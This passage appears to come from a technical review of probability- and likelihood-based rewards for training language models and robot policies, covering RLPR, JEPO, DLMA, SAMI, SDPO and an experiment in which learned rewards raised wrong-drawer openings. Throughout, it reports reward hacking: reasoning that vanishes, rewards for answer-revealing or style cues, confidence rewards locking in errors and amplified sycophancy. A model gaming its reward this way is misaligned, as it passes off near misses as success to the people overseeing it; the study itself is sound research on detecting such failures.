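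The logarithm explains the difference. Raising a correct answer's probability from 0.01% to 1% adds 4.6 to the log-probability but only 0.01 to the probability. Raising it from 50% to 100% adds 0.7 to the log-probability and 0.5 to the probability. Training on log-probability therefore rewards a model most for never ruling out the correct answer, so the model spreads its probability over everything plausible, while training on probability rewards committing to the best guess. JEPO should fall between the two, and in a separate comparison with four attempts per question, it gave higher sampled accuracy than log-probability and lower than probability for both models on both datasets.

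Likelihood and accuracy can also diverge. Fine-tuning without reasoning made the reference answers far more probable than training with a right-or-wrong reward did, yet the fine-tuned model got only 14% of the problems right. Tang and colleagues saw the opposite mismatch when they trained a 70-billion-parameter model with a right-or-wrong reward. Its accuracy on new problems rose while the likelihood of the reference answers did not improve. Their checker accepted any equivalent expression, so the model could get better at the task while favouring other ways of writing the answer, which is another case of surface-form competition.

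### Long answers: the reasoning disappears

On proofs, training with the rewards that worked at all made models stop writing out the reasoning that the rewards were meant to train. The table shows results for Llama on NuminaProof. The lengths include formatting, which accounts for the 5 tokens in the last row.

| Training | Perplexity of the reference proof | Length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
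| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning on proofs, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The probability reward had no effect, as expected from the calculation for a 200-token answer. Training with the other rewards left so little reasoning that it amounted to ordinary fine-tuning, so it made the reference proofs about as probable as ordinary fine-tuning did. The same happened with Qwen and on Alpaca. On the short maths answers, log-probability training also shortened the reasoning at first, but the length then recovered.

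Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to a correlation between the length of the model's reasoning and the log-probability of the reference answer. They had the untrained model write 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 questions and found that, for a given question, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability. Across all the proof questions, the correlation was close to zero and slightly positive, but training compares attempts at the same question, so the negative correlation is the relevant one. They also found that the untrained model predicted a reference proof better straight after the question than after its own reasoning, so deleting the reasoning immediately improved the prediction.

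That explains why the reasoning gets shorter, but not why its length never recovers on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may simply take longer to learn, because it is harder to work out which of several hundred tokens helped. They point out that this doesn't explain why training on log-probability shortens the reasoning for short answers when training on probability doesn't. Another suggestion is that a long answer, unlike a two-token one, gives the network enough steps to reason internally as it writes. A proof also includes its own working, so a separate plan may add little.

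They tried three remedies:

- A stronger KL penalty kept the reasoning long but lowered the log-probability of the reference proofs.
- A penalty for each token below a minimum length, with minimums from 100 to 500 tokens, had the same two effects.
- A "warm start" first fine-tuned the model to predict proofs after its own reasoning, so that the reasoning would no longer get in the way. Its length then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the result only matched fine-tuning.

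The warm start is the most informative of the three. It removed the initial disadvantage, and the reasoning persisted, but the reasoning still made no measurable contribution.

Tang and colleagues got a better result with JEPO. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs, and both gave new reference proofs a higher likelihood than fine-tuning did, after the same number of passes through the data and at the end of training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this training lasted about ten times as long as theirs, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were larger too, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. When Tang and colleagues removed the fine-tuning part of the update, progress stopped at a worse level, the reverse of what they saw on short answers. They think reasoning about a proof tends to be a rough outline, which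 leaves the model with most of the work of writing the proof.

Both groups measured success on proofs by the likelihood of the reference proof, and neither had anyone grade the trained models' proofs. Given the mismatch on short answers, it's uncertain whether JEPO's advantage would appear in graded proofs.

*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes reasoning also disappearing under ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, on tasks such as labelling text according to a subjective standard. Response length fell sharply after about 70 training steps, once the model had learned to guess the label directly, which brought at least as much reward. With both kinds of reward, reasoning seems to disappear when it doesn't raise the reward early in training.

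### Whether the reward recognises good reasoning

*RLPR* directly tests how well the mean token probability separates correct responses from incorrect ones. A model wrote eight responses to each question, and people judged whether each was correct. The test kept 50 general and 50 maths questions that had both correct and incorrect responses, and computed the AUROC within each question, which is the comparison that matters for training.

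The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the mean token probability scored about 0.90 on the general questions, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a model trained to verify answers. On maths, the rule-based checker scored 0.95 and the trained verifier 0.92, and the mean token probability again scored higher than the verifier. Even a model with half a billion parameters gave better rewards than the trained verifier. This is strong evidence that the reward can separate reasoning that leads to a correct answer from reasoning that doesn't.

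The averaging works less well when the wrong answer is close to the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer has 20 tokens, and good reasoning gives each of them a probability of 0.95. Other reasoning leads to an answer that differs in one decisive word, so the reference answer's word has a probability of 0.01 while the other 19 tokens still have 0.95.

| Reward | Good reasoning | Reasoning that gets one word wrong |
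|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Probability | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| Log-probability | −1.0 | −5.6 |

If the unlikely word were a harmless synonym, the figures would be the same. Averaging is therefore equally lenient toward synonyms and near misses, while the other two formulas penalize both. *RLPR* argues that partial credit is a strength because, when the reference answer is 200, an answer of 199 is generally better than 1. That may help a model learn arithmetic, but in a specification one wrong word may change the required behaviour.

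In *RLPR*'s experiments, replacing the average with the product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. This is probably because the training data included answers of any length, and the product becomes tiny for long ones. On the short answers in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' tests, the two formulas performed about equally.

*RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction is the same for every attempt at a given question, so it can't change their order, but the cut-off gives the same score of zero to all reasoning that makes the answer less likely. Without this step, accuracy on TheoremQA was 2.7 points lower.

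Long reasoning may weaken the reward. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) finds that answer probabilities distinguish less between pieces of reasoning as the reasoning gets longer, and links this to the reward collapsing in training. *RLPR* found almost no correlation between the reward and the length of a response. The two findings are compatible, because the average reward can stay level while the gap between good and bad reasoning narrows. *RLPR* also capped responses at 3,072 tokens, so its result is weak evidence about models that reason for much longer.

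### Right answers from unsound reasoning

*RLPR*'s annotators judged whether responses were correct, so its test doesn't show whether the reward can detect a correct answer reached by a bad argument. The reward probably can't, because it depends only on how probable the reference answer is after the reasoning, and reasoning that ends by stating the correct answer makes that answer very probable even if the argument is bad.

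*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that right-or-wrong rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, since these rewards don't distinguish a derived answer from one found by searching. A reference-answer reward doesn't distinguish them either.

The choice of formula does affect whether training discourages guessing. The policy can't see the reference answer, so it can only state its own guess or an answer it has memorised from earlier passes through the data. Suppose its best guess has a 30% chance of being correct. If the reasoning doesn't commit to an answer, the reference answer has a probability of 0.3. If the reasoning states the guess, say the probability becomes 0.99 when the guess is correct and 0.001 when it's wrong. The average probability is about 0.3 either way, so the probability reward neither encourages nor discourages stating the guess. The average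 log-probability falls from −1.2 to −4.8, so the log-probability reward strongly discourages it. This fits the spread-out answers of models trained on log-probability. It may also partly explain why longer reasoning, which often commits to a conclusion, scored badly at the start of training.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) treats a sudden rise in the answer's probability as a warning sign. It trains one model to rewrite questions so that another can solve them, and penalises a rewrite that makes the correct answer too much easier to predict, on the grounds that it has probably leaked the answer. A reference-answer reward rewards the same rise. The only difference is where the helpful text comes from, and we can't tell from the probability whether that text explains the answer or gives it away.

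A better test removes the suspected shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts reasoning as a shortcut if its answer passes when a hint or a loophole in the checker is present but fails when it is removed. An equivalent test for a reference-answer reward would delete any sentence in the reasoning that states the answer and measure how much of the reward remains. Sound reasoning should keep most of the reward, because the earlier steps still lead to the answer.

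Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, acknowledge the risk but measure only the accuracy of final answers. They compared a log-probability reward with a right-or-wrong reward on the same 21,204 training questions. Both rewards raised average accuracy on seven maths and science benchmarks from 28.8% to about 31.5%. On four general-knowledge benchmarks, the log-probability reward did better, at 36.4% against 34.6%. These accuracies are for the most likely answers, the setting in which log-probability also did well for Kwiatkowski and colleagues.

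Piao and Park then tried to reward individual steps. They compared each reasoning token's log-probability when the prompt included the correct answer with its log-probability under the original model without the answer, and gave more credit to tokens that were more likely with the answer. Without limits, this method made training unstable and lowered the general average to 34.3%. When they limited extreme values and prevented the adjustment from reversing the overall reward, the averages rose to 34.0% on maths and science and 37.0% on general knowledge.

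Giving a model the answer raises the probability of useful steps, but also of text that states the answer directly. Piao and Park warn that their signal may respond to "answer-revealing cues", so it could reward text that reveals the answer instead of the step that justifies it.

### Rewards from the model's own confidence

Some methods drop the reference answer and reward a model for being sure of itself. One version uses entropy:

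reward = −(average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities)

This is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single token at each step. Another method samples several answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority.

Confidence rewards can reinforce a model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time. A reference-answer reward favours the correct answer, but a majority reward favours the wrong one, and repeated training pushes the wrong answer's probability towards 100%. The reward is then at its maximum, so it cannot correct the mistake. Like the endogenous reward, confidence rewards can only strengthen what the model has already learned.

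Methods that train without reference answers can still raise benchmark scores, because a capable model's most common answer is often correct. *RLPR* compares its method with TTRL, which uses majority votes. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, TTRL raised the average over seven benchmarks from 40.9 to 50.4, and *RLPR* reached 53.6. TTRL scored higher on MATH-500, with 82.1 against 78.0, but it was trained on those same questions, without their answers. On general reasoning, *RLPR* led by 56.1 to 50.5. The two methods used different training questions, so the gap doesn't measure the value of a reference answer exactly. *RLPR* also notes that minimising entropy reduces the diversity of a model's output and improves reasoning only in certain model families.

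In a 2026 review of this work, Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that confidence rewards tend to lead to reward hacking or a loss of diversity. They also conclude that these rewards generally can't outperform rewards based on true correctness unless the model already produces correct answers often enough.

Longer reasoning could make the problem worse. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* cites evidence from vision-language models that the probability of an answer can come to depend more on whether it is consistent with the model's reasoning and less on whether it is correct. Reasoning that leads firmly to a wrong conclusion still gets a low reward when there is a reference answer, but it gets a high one under a confidence reward.

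## Training language models on how much an instruction raises a response's probability

A reference-answer reward needs a correct answer for every question. Politeness has no correct answer, but a developer can describe it in a sentence, and a language model can score any response against that sentence:

score = log p(response | question, instruction) − log p(response | question)

The increase in a response's log-probability when the instruction is added is the log-likelihood ratio from the first section, with a written reply as the behaviour. A common variant subtracts the log-probability under the opposite instruction rather than the log-probability without the instruction.

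Suppose someone asks "Can I borrow your pen?" and the reply is "Sorry, I need it". The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability after "be polite" | Probability after "be rude" | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.40 | 0.05 | +2.08 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| I | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.69 |
| need | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Whole reply | 0.0096 | 0.0006 | +2.77 |

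The reply is 16 times as probable after "be polite" as after "be rude", and "Sorry" accounts for three quarters of the score. By Bayes' rule, a reader who initially thought the two instructions equally likely could be 94% sure after seeing the reply that the writer had been told to be polite. The score therefore measures how clearly a response indicates which instruction the writer was given. A response usually does this by following the instruction, but it can also do so in other ways.

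### Moving a prompt into the weights

This line of work began as a way to save computation. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote a prompt of 14 conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved their models' behaviour but used up space and computing time in every conversation. Their remedy, context distillation, trains a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as the original model with it. The training minimises

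KL(original model with the prompt ‖ new model without it)

over text from a large corpus.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would have a different effect. If the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63, a model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning a model on the list raises the probability it assigns to such lists, but doesn't make it predict 64 at the start of a new text.

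Askell and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They had the models complete 1,000 text openings, half toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. Distillation lowered toxicity about as much as the prompt did. On the toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size. People who chatted with the models slightly preferred the prompted versions to the distilled ones.

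The same paper used a log-likelihood ratio, though only to choose between answers in its evaluations.

### Scoring with opposite prompts

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, turned the ratio into a training signal. Their method, DLMA, has three steps:

1. The model answers each question twice, once with a prompt asking for a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and once with a prompt asking for an illegal, unethical and toxic one.
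2. The same model scores both answers by their log-probability under the first prompt minus their log-probability under the second.
3. Training widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers, as in the preference training that Razin and colleagues studied. The required gap grows with the difference between the two scores, up to a limit.

The method includes step 2 because the first prompt doesn't always produce the better answer. In Liu and colleagues' example, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the reply begins "That is". The word "not" should be more probable under the ethical prompt than under the other prompt, and "good" should be less probable.

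The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on two harmlessness datasets and one helpfulness dataset. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of other models. The table shows the results, in percent, for the 7B model on one of the harmlessness datasets. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| DLMA compared with | DLMA wins | DLMA loses |
|---|---|---|
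| The starting model | 55 | 8 |
| The starting model with the ethical prompt | 47 | 18 |
| Context distillation | 42 | 15 |
| DLMA without the scores from step 2 | 30 | 17 |
| The same type of training on human preferences | 45 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 40 | 38 |

The fourth row shows how much the likelihood score contributed. The score helped, but the model without it still tied more than half the time. Much of the gain therefore comes from generating the pairs with opposite prompts.

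The likelihood score was accurate only on the model's own writing. On pairs that the model had generated with the two prompts, it agreed with GPT-4 77% of the time for the 7B model and 82% for the 13B. When asked to name the better answer in words, the same models agreed with GPT-4 only about 56% of the time. On the dataset's original answers, which the model had not written, the score agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

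Liu and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the score merely recovers which prompt produced each answer, by generating both answers with the same prompt. GPT-4 still tended to prefer the higher-scoring answers. The researchers suggest instead that answers from other sources differ in many ways besides harmlessness, and that these differences also affect the ratio. This is a concern for reinforcement learning with a frozen scorer, because the policy's text becomes less like the scorer's own as training goes on.

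### Raising mutual information with written principles

In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) train a model so that its responses depend more on the principles in its prompt. In their method, SAMI, a language model first writes principles and their opposites, such as "talk like a pirate" and "don't talk like a pirate". The model being trained then answers a question under each of two contrasting sets of principles. The training program computes the log-probability of both answers under both sets, which gives a two-by-two table. Training raises each answer's log-probability under the set that produced it, relative to the other entries in the same row and column.

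This maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between principles and responses, which is the log-likelihood ratio averaged over both. With two sets of principles, one half of the objective is

log [2 × p(answer | own principles) / (p(answer | own principles) + p(answer | other principles))]

which can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. The reply about the pen would already earn 0.63. Once the principles behind an answer are clear, making them more obvious brings almost no further gain from this half, whereas the plain ratio has no upper limit.

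SAMI also has a different goal from context distillation. The user still puts the principles in the prompt, and training makes the model respond to them more strongly.

After training on dialogue this way, Mistral-7B beat its starting version in 66% of comparisons on requests for help and 77% on harmful requests, with GPT-4 judging which answer fitted the principles better. It also narrowly beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, winning 54% and 57% of comparisons. For summaries, Mixtral-8x7B learned from principles written by that smaller instruction-tuned model and then beat it 65% of the time.

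The best evidence that SAMI teaches a general skill comes from Llama 3 70B. Fränken and colleagues trained it on 15 summarising principles and tested it on five others. The trained model beat its starting version 60% of the time on the training principles and 63% on the new ones. With written reasoning before each summary, the win rates were 68% and 67%.

A later study, *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), compared SAMI with ordinary preference training on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAMI-trained model followed the written principles better in 57.5% of comparisons. The researchers first tried generating the training data with the base model itself, but switched to data from the instruction-tuned version.

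Neither DLMA nor SAMI has been tested on near misses, such as a polite fifteen-word refusal when the instruction is "decline politely in under ten words". Both contrast a principle with its opposite, and a judge then decides which of two answers is better overall. These experiments don't show whether the likelihood ratio would rank the fifteen-word refusal below one that meets the word limit.

### A model with feedback scores its own attempt

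In the self-distillation methods of 2026, the extra text in the scorer's prompt is usually feedback or a solution instead of a general principle. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. The model attempts a question without help. The training program then adds the feedback to the prompt and has the model score every token of the attempt:

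token score = log p(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) − log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B is asked to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and its function includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." Most tokens keep roughly the same probability, and the clearly negative scores fall where the code sets the end of the range. The likelihoods therefore locate the error in a nearly correct function without a corrected solution. This is a single example, and Hübotter and colleagues didn't measure how often such scores are right.

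Training with SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on recent programming-contest problems from 27.9% to 48.8%. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and, where available, one of the model's own successful solutions. GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same credit based on whether the attempt passed, raised accuracy to 41.2%. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt at the same question, SDPO averaged 70.2% over two models and GRPO averaged 66.6%. SDPO's answers were also about a third as long as GRPO's.

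The gains depend on the scorer's ability to use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen scorer and 49.3% with a slowly updated one. When the current policy was the scorer, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged.

In these experiments, a checker ran the code or picked out the successful attempts, and the likelihoods turned that outcome into credit for individual tokens. The results therefore aren't evidence that likelihoods can provide a reward without success labels.

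### Why the optimum is the instructed model

SDPO and *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reverse the KL divergence from 2021. The average now runs over text that the policy writes itself. For a fixed instruction and a frozen scorer p, this amounts to reinforcement learning on log p(response | question, instruction) with an entropy bonus, as Hübotter and colleagues point out. Another way to write the same objective is

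average of the score − KL(policy ‖ p without the instruction)

where the average is over the policy's responses. This is the log-likelihood ratio with a KL penalty of strength 1, so the optimum, as in the theory section, is the instructed model's own distribution.

Training of this kind can make instructed behaviour permanent, so that the policy responds politely even without an instruction to do so. If the scoring model responds to an instruction incorrectly, the training can't correct that error. For example, a policy distilled perfectly from the model in Rana's experiments would use forbidden words as often as that model did.

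A policy can move past the instructed model if the ratio has more weight relative to the penalty. A contrasting score, which subtracts the response's log-probability under the opposite instruction instead of under no instruction, has this effect. If the log-probability without any instruction is midway between those under the two opposites, the contrasting score is exactly twice the ordinary one, which is the same as halving the penalty. This may partly explain why DLMA's model beat the prompted one, although its preference training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Moving further in the same direction makes a polite model more polite, but it also amplifies any errors in how the model interprets the instruction.

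SDPO's policy also ended up more accurate than the initial scorer. This is consistent with the formula, because running the code from each new attempt produced new feedback, and the scorer's weights improved along with the policy's.

### Scores that don't separate right from wrong

In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores are higher for correct solutions. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. For each attempted solution, another model wrote one helpful explanation and one that was plausible but wrong. The score was the attempt's log-probability given the helpful explanation minus its log-probability given the wrong one, with some adjustments for training.

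The AUROC was 0.505, no better than guessing. A separate model with the same information picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the explanations contained enough information to make the choice. However, the helpful explanations hid some numbers and often included formatting advice, while the wrong ones stated explicit values. These differences in style could have obscured the effect of the mathematics.

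Nguyen and colleagues then added the token scores to a right-or-wrong reward in five ways. Accuracy ended between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for the right-or-wrong reward alone.

On biology questions, the same kind of test gave the opposite result. Qwen3-8B scored its attempts with the correct answer in the prompt, and the AUROC was 0.924 without written reasoning and 0.813 with it. Training raised accuracy from 31.5% to 58.3% without written reasoning and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it. Correct attempts may have been easier to separate from incorrect ones here, since an attempt that ends with the answer stated in the prompt will gain probability whatever its reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues recommend measuring the AUROC before training, which requires some attempts with known outcomes.

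Weak or negative effects also appear in other work on mathematics. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that 100 steps of self-distillation lowered a model's average score on five sets of competition problems from 16.1% to 15.2%.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) comes closest to a near-miss test of the text in the scorer's prompt. It trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen models on maths with incorrect solutions in the prompt. These came from problems that a stronger model had solved at least once, so most were probably near misses. Training still worked. In the text-only experiments, much of the signal came from the wording around the solution rather than the solution, and most attempts stopped before reaching an answer. This helps anyone without verified solutions, but it suggests that the score depends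 little on whether the demonstration is right.

### Echoes, style and improbable text

If the reply about the pen began with "Politely", that word might have a probability of 0.01 after "be polite" and 0.0001 after "be rude". That word alone would score 4.6 points, more than the whole of "Sorry, I need it", even if the rest of the reply were an insult.

Something similar happens in self-distillation. *VISTA* (2026) gives examples from Qwen3-8B in which the scorer, with a reference solution in its prompt, favours continuations that open with "reference solution said". Training can therefore teach the policy to cite a solution it has never seen. Hübotter and colleagues tried adding the policy's failed attempt to the scorer's prompt. When asked to write a new solution, the scorer then reproduced the attempt's result 30% of the time, up from 10%, and the trained policy's accuracy fell from 48.3%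 to 44.5%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, concludes that a complete solution is the least transferable thing to give the scorer and that more abstract guidance works better.

Token scores can also reward style. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that in one reply to a coding problem, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored as highly as the choice of algorithm. To correct for this, they score the same reply with the same feedback after an unrelated question, then subtract a tenth of that log-probability. In the example, the correction reinforced relevant words such as "swap" and penalised "median", which belonged to a wrong approach. It also gave the best overall results on coding, science and tool-use tests with two models. It would work less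 well for an instruction like "be polite", because replies should be polite whatever the question, and the correction would subtract part of the reward for politeness.

*RLCSD* (2026) tries to cancel the effect of style by placing correct and incorrect solutions in identical templates and subtracting one score from the other. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) uses a checker to decide whether training reinforces or discourages an attempt, and uses the likelihood ratio only to set how much each token counts. An undeserved score can then misplace credit within an attempt, but it can't make training reinforce an attempt that failed the check.

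Length adds to the problem, because with a plain sum, each extra courtesy raises a reply's score. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that SAMI has a length bias. In their dialogue tests, they averaged the win rates for longer and shorter answers separately so that this bias would not inflate the results.

The ratio also ignores how probable a response is. A garbled string with a log-probability of −60 after "be polite" and −75 after "be rude" would score +15, far above any sensible reply in the example. Under the full objective with a KL penalty of 1, the string would almost never appear, because its probability under the instructed model is e^−60. Such strings become a danger when the penalty is weaker. Fränken and colleagues found that SAMI produces "gibberish" after too much training, and they limited Mistral-7B to a total of 12 training updates. They attribute the gibberish to over-optimisation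 in general, and they didn't check whether it was improbable under both sets of principles.

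## What optimisation does to near misses

Near misses are harder to notice in a trained policy's output than gibberish, because they look like competent work. Training can make near misses and successes more common at the same time. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues counted the two separately. They trained robot policies on frozen reward models and labelled every attempt using the simulator's record of the objects' final positions, which the reward models did not receive.

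### More successes and more wrong drawers

The main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer started partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

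Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts. In the main runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames of each attempt. Control runs rewarded the robot for how far the middle drawer actually opened. The table shows the changes in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
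| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6 points in the last row are within the margin of error. Every run on a learned reward increased wrong-drawer openings, and Luo and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the main comparison with new training runs. In this experiment, the reward from RoboReward-8B, Lee and colleagues' trained grader, was the average grade implied by the probabilities of the five answer tokens, so it was similar in form to an answer-token reward.

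The second row is surprising because *Robometer* (2026) reports 18 correct success detections and no false ones when its developers used the recipe in their own robot training. The recipe ends an attempt once the success probability passes a threshold. On a separate collection of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that this test accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer openings and only 73% of the successes. Accurate detection on one task is evidently weak evidence of accuracy on another task that includes a plausible wrong object.

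To see where the extra wrong-drawer openings came from, they compared 2,560 pairs of attempts, one before training and one after, with the same starting conditions within each pair. The pairs came from a different starting policy, on which the effect was smaller. Training turned 302 attempts that had achieved little into successes and 189 into wrong-drawer openings. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer openings, and 50 wrong-drawer openings became successes. Training mostly taught the policy to open drawers without teaching it which one to open.

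The effect also appeared on a real robot arm, which ran the simulator-trained policies without further training. Over 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the Robometer-trained policies 24.2%, and the policies trained on the true opening 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true opening. The 14-point gap in wrong-drawer openings between the two kinds of trained policy has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 25 points.

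### Why the accuracy check passed

An exact formula links Robometer's two AUROCs from the first section, 0.850 against all failures and 0.539 against wrong-drawer openings:

AUROC against all failures = w × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − w) × (AUROC against other failures)

where w is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy failed 424 times and opened the wrong drawer in 72 of those attempts, so w is 0.17. Against the other 352 failures, Robometer's AUROC was 0.914, which gives

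0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer opening above every success, the first term would be zero and the overall AUROC would still be 0.76. The results for the other starting policy were close to this. Over 20,992 attempts from before, during and after training, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but against wrong-drawer openings it was 0.372, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 were wrong-drawer openings.

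TOPReward's overall AUROC of 0.965 for success detection could hide the same problem.

### Which outcomes spread

Under a KL penalty of strength b, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by exp(reward/b) and rescales, as the theory section explained. Adding up the attempts that share an outcome gives

new share = old share × (average of exp(reward/b) for that outcome) / (average of exp(reward/b) for all attempts)

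When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all the attempts it competes with. An unskilled policy mostly produces fumbles, so a near miss can spread by scoring higher than they do, even if it scores lower than success.

Suppose a policy starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong-drawer openings and 69% other failures, close to the shares in the experiment. Let every success earn 0.8, every wrong-drawer opening 0.7 and every other failure 0.1. The average reward is then 0.30. With b = 0.5, the weights are

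- success: 0.17 × exp(1.6) = 0.84
- wrong drawer: 0.14 × exp(1.4) = 0.57
- other failure: 0.69 × exp(0.2) = 0.84

Dividing by their total of 2.25 gives about 37% successes, 25% wrong-drawer openings and 37% other failures. Successes have more than doubled, both overall and relative to fumbling, but wrong-drawer openings have nearly doubled too.

The next table continues the example with weaker penalties and adds a case in which the wrong drawer earns 0.9, more than success.

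| Penalty strength b | Success, wrong drawer earns 0.7 | Wrong drawer | Success, wrong drawer earns 0.9 | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 31% | 40% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 10% | 14% | 86% |

If success gets a higher reward than opening the wrong drawer, the policy opens the wrong drawer more often at first, then less often as it concentrates on the best-scoring behaviour. If opening the wrong drawer gets the higher reward, the success rate rises at first and later falls below its starting level. At b = 0.5 the two cases look similar because the success rate has roughly doubled in both.

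Luo and colleagues also observed the later decline when they restricted the policy to choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise for its movement generator. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts, and wrong-drawer openings rose from 8 to 54. Across 26 tests with restricted policies, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. The predictions used each run's actual gain in reward to set b, so they tested which outcomes would become more common, not how far training would go.

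When the penalty is weak, an outcome's average reward isn't enough to predict whether it will become more common, because the exponential magnifies the highest rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, in language models trained on human preferences, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(reward/b) among the starting model's responses, where b is the strength of the penalty. A few flattering answers with very high rewards could therefore make flattery more common even if most flattering answers scored modestly.

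### A prediction about coloured cubes

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so the alternative to stacking the decoy was usually stacking the red cube rather than a fumbled attempt. The prediction therefore depended on whether Robometer scored stacks of the decoy above stacks of the red cube.

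Robometer tended to give higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. When the decoy was almost the same red as the target, position affected the score more than colour did. The researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would become more common during training if the near-red decoy was in the higher-scoring position. They predicted no increase if the cubes swapped places, or if training also included a blue decoy, which Robometer's scores separated more clearly from the target.

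All three predictions were right. With the near-red decoy in the favoured position, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the true outcome eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, training on Robometer also eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success to 88%. With both decoy colours in training, wrong-object stacks fell to zero and success reached 84%.

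The 88% is somewhat suspect because the reward still favoured the same position as before, and the right cube was now in that position. Testing only that arrangement would have made the reward look excellent.

The rule correctly predicted the direction in all nine studies of this kind, and seven of those predictions were made before training. Checking a reward this way took between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. On a real robot, a person could label videos of 120 to 512 attempts by hand. But the check can't catch a near miss that the starting policy never commits, and full training can create new behaviour. Two simulated tasks are also a small basis for a general rule, even with repeated runs.

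### Remedies that failed and remedies that worked

Stopping training early limits the increase in near misses but does not prevent it. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-drawer openings had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at four successive checkpoints, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points.

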